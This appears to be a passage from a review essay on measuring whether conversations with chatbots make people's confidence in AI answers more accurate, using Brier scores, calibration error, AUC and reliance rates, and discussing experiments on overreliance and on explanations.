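More forecasts help, but a comparison between groups can still be misleading. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used expected calibration error (ECE) to compare people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. They argued that a possible underestimate of the error mattered little because they were interested in differences. That is reasonable if the bias is about the same for both measures of confidence. But *Mitigating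 Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias is larger for better-calibrated forecasts, especially in small samples. If a conversation improved people's calibration, ECE could therefore understate the improvement.

ECE also doesn't measure discrimination. Pavlovic notes that any forecaster who always gives the overall rate has an ECE of 0, and the tenant does this before the conversation. Her ECE rises to 0.06 after conversation B, even though her forecasts have become much more useful.

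### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is another measure of discrimination. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. In their example, someone rated how abnormal 109 brain scans looked, and the AUC was 0.893. If one scan from a patient with disease and one from a patient without it were picked at random, the ratings would put them in the right order about 89% of the time.

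For the chatbot, the charity compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got the higher forecast + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. After conversation B, the right answer has the higher forecast in 15 pairs, the two are tied in eight, and the wrong answer has the higher forecast in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (15 + 4) ÷ 24 = 0.79. Before the conversation and after conversation A, every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The tenant who got conversation B backwards has an AUC of 0.21, which shows that she had the order wrong. The discrimination part of the Brier score does not show this.

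Ties are common in people's forecasts, and how they are scored changes the AUC. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues gives tied pairs no credit. Taken literally, it would reduce the AUC after conversation B to 0.63 and give the tenant an AUC of 0 before the conversation, although Steyvers and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level. Anyone comparing published values should check how the researchers handled ties.

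The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't measure overconfidence. If the tenant gave 99% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, their AUC would be a perfect 1, but their Brier score would be 0.324, almost as bad as after conversation A.

Ten questions are also too few to establish that someone can discriminate. If the tenant had chosen at random which six answers got 90% and which four got 30%, she would have done at least as well as she did after conversation B about 12% of the time. Her AUC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.16 by Hanley and McNeil's method, so it is less than two standard errors above the 0.5 expected by chance.

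### How the chatbot's accuracy affects the scores

Suppose the charity tests a stronger chatbot that gets 95 of 100 questions right. A tenant who gives every answer 95% has a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than the 0.162 after conversation B, although she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Even if she gave every answer 100%, she would score 0.05.

A tenant who can spot some of the errors improves her Brier score only slightly. Say she gives 70% to ten answers, of which three are wrong, and 98% to the other 90, of which two are wrong. Her AUC is 0.76, close to the 0.79 after conversation B. But her Brier score is 0.041, only 0.007 better than that of the tenant who says 95% every time, whereas conversation B improved the score by 0.078.

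The difference arises because discrimination cannot exceed base uncertainty, which is 0.24 when the chatbot is right 60% of the time and 0.0475 when it is right 95% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery recommend comparing scores directly only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases. If a charity compared Brier scores across two chatbots, the gap would mostly reflect differences between the chatbots rather than how well people forecast their reliability.

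The AUC does not shrink in this way, but it is imprecise when errors are rare. With 95 right answers and five wrong ones, the standard error of this tenant's AUC is about 0.14. If the tenant could tell right from wrong answers equally well with 50 of each, it would be about 0.05. The charity's additional set of questions that the chatbot often gets wrong would therefore make the AUC more precise. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions across the range of the models' internal confidence. The three models they tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, got between 50% and 63% of them right, but all three are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

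When an event is rare, a skilled forecaster can be right less often than someone who never predicts it. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported in 1884 that his tornado forecasts had been right more than 95% of the time; over 2,803 forecasts, the figure was 96.6%. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley did have some skill. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 warnings but only 23 of the 2,703 times he gave no warning, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. Similarly, someone who picks out suspicious answers from a very accurate chatbot can make more mistakes than a person who accepts everything, yet have a much better idea of where the errors are.

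The chatbot's accuracy also determines whether a rise in trust is good or bad. In conversation A, the tenant's confidence in every answer rises from 60% to 90%. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, her Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33. If it is right 90% of the time, her score improves from 0.18 to 0.09. Such improvements may become more common as models get better, because people who base their expectations on older chatbots may well start with estimates that are too low.

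### Confidence in one's own forecasts

The tenant's forecast that an answer has a 60% chance of being right doesn't show how sure she is of the 60%. She might have checked dozens of the chatbot's answers, or she might be guessing. A conversation could make her much surer of her forecast without changing it, and no measure described so far would detect this.

The charity can find out by asking for a range. Suppose the tenant expects the chatbot to get six of the next ten questions right, and before the conversation she is 80% sure the number will be between three and nine. Afterwards she still expects six but is 80% sure it will be between five and seven. Gneiting and Raftery propose an "interval score" for such ranges, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the true value lies outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the size of the miss. If the chatbot gets six right,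 her score improves from 6 to 2. If it gets nine right, the old range still scores 6, but the new one scores 2 + 10 × 2 = 22. Averaging the scores over many people and sets of questions shows whether their extra certainty was justified.

Another method is to ask people how well they think they did. A forecast above 50% counts as a call that the answer is right, and one below 50% as a call that it is wrong. By this count, the tenant makes six correct calls after conversation A and eight after conversation B. If she believes she made nine each time, she overestimates herself by three after A and by one after B. Such overestimates are common. In a study described in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people tended to be overconfident when estimating how well they would do at trivia questions and at predicting American football results and Academy Awards.

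"Overconfidence" can therefore refer to confidence in the chatbot or in one's own judgement, and a forecaster can have too much of one and too little of the other. A tenant who gives each of ten answers a 10% chance of being correct, when six are correct, underestimates the chatbot's accuracy by 50 percentage points. But she is also 90% sure that each answer is wrong, and only four are, so she greatly overestimates her own judgement.

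People may also fail to distinguish these quantities. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each prediction, rate its trustworthiness and estimate its accuracy, all on scales from 0 to 100. The correlations among the three ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Asking concrete questions about the range or the number of correct calls should help, because participants then have to think about a particular count instead of a general feeling.

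### When the measures disagree

The tenant's results on the main measures are as follows.

| Question | Measure | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much does she trust the answers on average? | Average forecast | 60% | 90% | 66% |
| Are her forecasts too high or too low overall? | Overconfidence | 0 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| Do her percentages match how often the answers are right? | ECE, one bin per percentage | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
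| Can she tell right answers from wrong ones? | AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| How accurate are her forecasts altogether? | Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.162 |

Conversation B worsened the tenant's overconfidence and ECE but improved her AUC and Brier score. These results are consistent because she lost a little calibration but gained a lot of discrimination. Her Brier score, which reflects both, improved because the gain was larger.

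The charity should choose a measure according to what it wants tenants to be able to do. If they have time to look up only a few answers, the AUC matters because it measures how well they can pick which ones to check first. If they have to decide whether an answer is safe enough to act on, calibration matters too, because they are relying on the percentages themselves. Suppose the tenant looks up any answer that she gives less than an 80% chance of being right. Before the conversation she would look up all ten. After conversation A she would look up none and act on four wrong answers. After conversation B she would look up four and catch three of the four errors. If she looked up only answers below 50%, conversation A would change nothing, because she would not have checked any before it either.

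The Brier score is the best main measure for the general question of whether a conversation makes people's views more accurate or only more confident. The charity should report it with its parts and the average forecast. It should also report the AUC, because the discrimination part of the Brier score does not show whether people gave higher probabilities to the events that happened.

A study should choose its measures before seeing the data. Ventura and colleagues compared people who had been warned about the program's limitations with people who had received little information. They measured calibration as the distance between people's judgements and six benchmarks of the program's performance, including its accuracy and its recall (the share of melanomas it caught). After adjusting for pre-existing differences, they found that this distance differed significantly between the groups on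 four of the six benchmarks using people's accuracy estimates, on three using trust ratings for each case, and on none using a general trust questionnaire. A researcher who chose among these results afterwards could report either that the warning affected calibration or that it did not.

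## What people's reliance on AI advice reveals about their beliefs

Most experiments on AI advice record whether people adopt the system's answer, not how likely they think it is to be right. The housing charity could do the same by counting how often tenants follow the chatbot's advice. This is simpler than collecting forecasts, and it measures the behaviour that helps or harms people. But the charity would then have to infer tenants' beliefs from their choices, and very different beliefs can lead to the same choice.

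### Answer, advice, answer again

In the usual study design, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI system's answer, and answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this design from research on advice between people and explained why the initial answer matters. Without it, if a tenant and a chatbot end up with the same wrong answer, researchers can't tell whether the tenant dropped a right answer because of the advice or was wrong from the start.

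Schemmer and colleagues set aside the questions on which the person and the system agree at the outset, because these don't show whom the person relied on. They calculate two rates from the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the advice when they were wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

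Suppose a tenant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and disagrees with the chatbot on 40 of them. The chatbot is right on 30 of the 40, and she switches to its answer on 24 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80. She is right on the other ten and keeps her answer on four, so her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also uses two simpler measures. The "agreement fraction" is the share of final answers that match the system's, and the "switch fraction" is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's advice. If the tenant keeps her answer wherever she and the chatbot agreed, her agreement fraction is 0.90 and her switch fraction is 0.75. Neither figure shows that six of her 30 switches were from a right answer to a wrong one.

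Either of Schemmer and colleagues' rates can also mislead on its own. Someone who always switches to the AI's advice has a perfect relative AI reliance of 1 but a relative self-reliance of 0. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

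The charity can find out whether people can tell right advice from wrong by comparing how often they switch to each. The tenant switched to 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so she could tell them apart to some extent. The same comparison casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' conclusions. They asked 199 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a small text-classification program that was wrong on half of the selected reviews. People who saw the advice without an explanation kept 71.9% of their right answers when the program was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice. But they switched to right advice only 29.6% of the time, barely more often than they switched to wrong advice (28.1%). They seem to have been reluctant to change their answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

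Participants who trusted the program more were more likely to switch to correct advice and less likely to keep their own correct answers. Trust made them more willing to follow the program, but there is no sign that it made them better at judging when to follow it.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice may make them cling to their answer, which Schemmer and colleagues suggest could explain why so few switched. It also differs from ordinary use, since tenants who ask a chatbot for help rarely write down their own answer first. The two rates also leave out cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake. These cases could be dangerous because people may examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). A forecast would show the resulting rise in confidence.

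### What a choice shows about a belief

When the tenant and the chatbot disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If she only wants the right answer, she should switch whenever she thinks the chatbot has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a conversation raised all her forecasts from 55% to 95%, she would still switch every time, and a study of reliance would detect no change. But if the chatbot is right on 60% of these questions, her Brier score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.36.

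It can also be sensible to follow a source one has little confidence in. A tenant who guesses on yes-or-no questions can expect to get half of them right. If she thinks a source is right 60% of the time, she should follow it every time, because she can then expect 60 right answers out of 100. If she followed it on 60 questions chosen at random and gave the opposite answer on the other 40, she could expect only 52. Her best policy gives her a relative self-reliance score of 0, the worst possible value, although her belief about the source may be exactly right.

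A housing lawyer who is right 95% of the time might think the same source is right 80% of the time but rarely follow it. The lawyer rates the source higher than the tenant does but relies on it less. People can also misjudge their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's finding that people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little.

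*Show me the evidence* (2026) points out that people may also accept wrong advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision. Even people's own accounts of their reliance are only a rough guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Differences in the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Ratings and behaviour also did not match closely in the study by Jones and colleagues.

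### When the advice is almost always wrong

When advice is usually good, following it is sensible, so researchers can't easily tell justified trust from blind trust. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, therefore chose questions on which the advice would be wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The advice came from StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of these questions wrong.

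In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong replies. This time, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with access to it declined 3%.

The remaining three experiments also tested payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In Studies 2 and 3 they could ask for advice, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

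| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, access to AI cut the rate of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as prompting answers to questions they would otherwise have skipped.

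In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the unpaid groups, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. In the paid groups, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. A confidence rating is not quite a probability, but unpaid participants' average confidence was close to their accuracy without AI (28% correct) and far above it with AI (10% correct).

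Payment slightly improved accuracy among people with AI, raising their share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to ask for advice, those who were paid asked less often. In Study 3, for example, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Payment also made "I don't know" answers somewhat more common among people with AI in Studies 3 and 4, which reminded people of the payment before every question. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on these answers, but they found no evidence of this.

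The paid groups also reveal more about belief, because unpaid participants lose nothing by giving a wrong answer and may pass on advice they doubt. With payment, answering is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. In Study 4, paid participants with AI answered 93% of the questions but got only 14% right, which works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions. Without AI, the loss was about 4 cents. If people were trying to earn money, they must usually have thought the advice was more likely right than wrong, though some may not have cared much about such small sums.

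These people were badly mistaken about the advice they saw, but their general view of AI may have been reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. As with the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the results provide little evidence of how often people are misled in ordinary use. The experiments also involved almost no conversation, because most participants with AI saw only a stored reply to each question.

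### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", which means deliberately handing part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator.

Researchers gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an older model. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

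In the initial experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. Since about half of the advice was wrong, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, roughly 5 percentage points more than those without it. But their average confidence was nearly 12 points higher, at 77.0% compared with 65.3%, so they overestimated their accuracy by more.

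In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were more discerning and not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback.

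"Surrender" is a stronger term than the behaviour supports. Shaw and Nave apply it whenever someone consults the chatbot, gets a wrong answer and adopts it, which happened in 73.2% of the cases where people received wrong advice. But a person might have thought hard about the explanation and found it convincing. They also did not ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the wrong advice was a mistake that people often make unaided, so some of those who "surrendered" would probably have given the same answer anyway. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the advice changed people's minds.

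### When the advice is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to the charity's test because they let people have open conversations and collected probabilities before and after. They gave 192 people four two-answer questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their best guess and how likely it was to be right, talked with GPT-3.5, and could then revise both. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly.

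In the study's statistical model, people's estimated accuracy rose from 56% before the conversation to 69% after it. Their observed accuracy after the conversation, across all participants, was 71%, significantly below the AI system's 75%. People would have done better by accepting the system's direct answers.

People's probabilities show that they could, to some extent, tell when the model was wrong. They moved towards its direct answer even when it was wrong, but not as far as when it was right. The average shifts would take someone who started at 50% to about 82% when the model's answer was right and 69% when it was wrong. Some of this difference came from the model changing its answer. In 72 conversations, people ended up right although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had caught it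 in contradictions, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both.

Recchia and colleagues also had half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer, before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and an exploratory analysis found that they were right more often when the model was wrong. But their Brier scores were worse by 0.046 on average. The researchers suggest that the other group deferred more to the model, which was right three times in four, so their extra confidence usually improved their scores.

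In another study, 106 freelancers read answers written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. Checking made them more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong. This was true even of those offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants answered 73% to 74% of the questions correctly. Ten people who searched the web without AI advice scored 73%, but the group was so small that the comparison is only rough.

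### Why advice can help in one experiment and harm in another

Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to AI made people much less accurate, while Recchia and colleagues found that it made them more accurate. Both results make sense if people follow most of the AI's advice, because their accuracy then depends mainly on how often the advice is right.

Shaw and Nave's figures give a rough idea of the break-even point. If q is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, people with access to it should solve

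71.0% × q + 31.5% × (1 − q)

of the puzzles. This equals the 45.8% that people solved alone when q is about 36%. If the chatbot were right 75% of the time, they would solve about 61%, which is better than they did alone but worse than the chatbot. If it were always wrong, they would solve only 31.5%. The break-even point would be different for other tasks, and people might also change how much they rely on the chatbot as its accuracy changes.

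To do better than the AI system alone, people have to reject its advice mostly when it is wrong. On the 40 questions where the tenant and the chatbot disagreed, she was right on ten at first and the chatbot was right on 30. After seeing its advice, she was right on 28. She kept four right answers when the chatbot was wrong, but she also rejected six of its right answers.

People working with an AI can sometimes outscore both the AI and people working alone, even if they can't spot the AI's errors. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking with a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that successful participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on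 the rest. People can do this with very little insight into the model, as long as they judge their own knowledge accurately.

People can also give better answers with AI and still misjudge how well they are doing. Koch describes experiments in which people used a language model to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. In one experiment, people's scores rose by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4.

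### Objections to the word "overreliance"

Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting wrong advice. This definition judges the decision by an outcome that the person could not yet see. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following it was a good policy. The guessing tenant who always follows a source that is right 60% of the time overrelies on 40 questions out of 100 by the outcome standard and on none by the strategy standard.

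The term "overreliance" can also imply a cause. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as typically unintentional and arising from mistaken trust or expectations. A person who follows wrong advice to avoid blame fits the behavioural definition but not this one. Usage varies widely. Dropping a wrong answer for right advice is called "beneficial over-reliance" in one set of labels compared in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, but Schemmer and colleagues would count it as correct reliance.

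The charity could avoid these disputes by reporting how often tenants switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and by asking tenants just before each final answer how likely the chatbot is to be right. Suppose the chatbot is right on 60% of questions of a certain kind, and two tenants switch to the same wrong answer on one of them. One had given that answer a 60% chance of being right, and the other 95%. The first tenant judged the chatbot accurately and was unlucky. The second overestimated the chatbot and may be less likely to check its next answer.

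## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Chatbots usually give reasons along with an answer. When a tenant asks how much notice she should get of a rent increase, the chatbot may state the notice period and then explain the rules for her type of tenancy. The explanation could help her judge the answer, since she might notice that it describes another country's law or that its dates don't add up. But it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

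Reasons of this kind are arguments that an answer is correct. They may not describe how the model reached the answer, but they can still help someone check it, just as a proof can help readers check a result that the mathematician first guessed.

### Experiments before chatbots

Researchers hoped that people would follow an AI system's advice when its explanation made sense and reject it when the explanation did not. Many early experiments seemed to support this, because people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that when the AI is more accurate than the people, they could improve just by following it more often, without getting any better at judging its advice. In one of the early experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51.1% right on their own and 74.6% with the AI's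 help, while the AI alone got 87.0%.

Bansal and colleagues selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review or gave a short argument about the logic question. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the net change was small.

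In a pilot with 150 people, the explanations increased reliance on wrong advice less when they highlighted words supporting both verdicts than when they highlighted only words supporting the AI's verdict. The researchers think that one-sided highlighting let people stop reading before they reached a reviewer's change of mind.

Another kind of explanation shows how the whole system works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. In the first, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. One group had no help. The other four saw the same predicted prices, but the formula used either two or eight features of the apartment and was either visible or hidden. The last two of the 12 test apartments had more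 bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high.

People who could see the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely, and people who could see a formula were less likely to correct its two bad predictions. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartments' odd layouts. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between people who could see a formula and people who couldn't almost disappeared. People may therefore understand a system well enough to predict its output and still miss its mistakes.

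### Judging a language model's answers

In a study published in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2025, Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge a language model's answers from its usual explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions from a pool of 350 for each model, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions from a pool of 336.

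The researchers compared people's forecasts with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For the exam questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model | Source of the confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
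|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Model's internal confidence | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People, usual explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Model's internal confidence | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | People, usual explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
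| | People, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between people and the model the "calibration gap", and the difference in AUC the "discrimination gap". The calibration gap was large for the two older models and small for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap was large for all three, and people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore contained useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey.

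On the exam questions, people were mostly overconfident. The selection of hard questions cannot fully explain this, because people's calibration was worst for PaLM2, which was right about as often on the selected questions (50%) as on the full collection (51%). But everyone in this experiment saw an explanation, so the results do not show whether the explanations caused the overconfidence.

A second experiment, with 179 people, gives better evidence on this question. The researchers had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and combined each phrase with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People gave higher forecasts when the explanation was longer, but did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

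This finding may understate how much ordinary explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The phrases about confidence were unrelated to whether the answer was right, and the model wrote its reasons to fit them. A long explanation of why the model was "not sure" of a right answer could mislead people more than the phrase alone.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

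Steyvers and colleagues then used the same data to estimate what would happen if a model said "not sure" only when its internal confidence was low, and "sure" only when it was high. They kept only the forecasts for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models (see table).

No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence in this way. Doing so might have helped people further, by letting them learn that the phrases were informative. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best scores on the same data, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. But for GPT-3.5, the average results over all the cut-offs they tried (an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649) were still better than those with the usual explanations.

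People's forecasts improved, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Someone who doubts an answer still has to find a better one, and few participants knew the subjects. Across the exam experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing which answers to doubt might be more useful to someone who can get help elsewhere, such as a tenant who can call an advice office.

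### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how explanations affect people's responses to right answers and, separately, to wrong ones. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared its responses in mid-2024 with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, both running on GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, links to three sources, or both. People also rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified its answer.

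| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When people saw the answer alone, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. People rated the explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, so they apparently could not tell good reasons from bad. Sources shown without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points but lowered agreement with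 wrong answers by 10.0.

The best kind of response depends on how often the model is right. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 63% of these questions right with the answer alone, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. Explanations would help mainly by persuading people to accept answers that were usually right. People who accepted every answer would get 90% right.

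Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open any. People were not randomly assigned to open sources, and more careful people may also be more likely to click. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant ones might make an answer look better supported without helping anyone check it.

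Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not add or remove these contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap.

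### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people ignore explanations when using them takes too much effort. They say people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of getting the answer right, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

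They tested this in five studies with 731 people in total, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On large mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and chose the right exit more often overall, so they had not just become more suspicious of the AI. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because following them through the maze took so much work. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted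 fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but not every result fits the theory. The researchers predicted a benefit on medium mazes but did not find one, and they suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. Yet in another study, people were willing to give up more of their pay for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on small ones. They may have valued the highlighting because it made the task easier, without using it to catch the AI's mistakes.

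### Explanations that cite evidence

Checking an explanation also takes less effort for someone who knows the subject. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with help from 16 AI systems built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI systems' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

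One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can work out that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept that answer.

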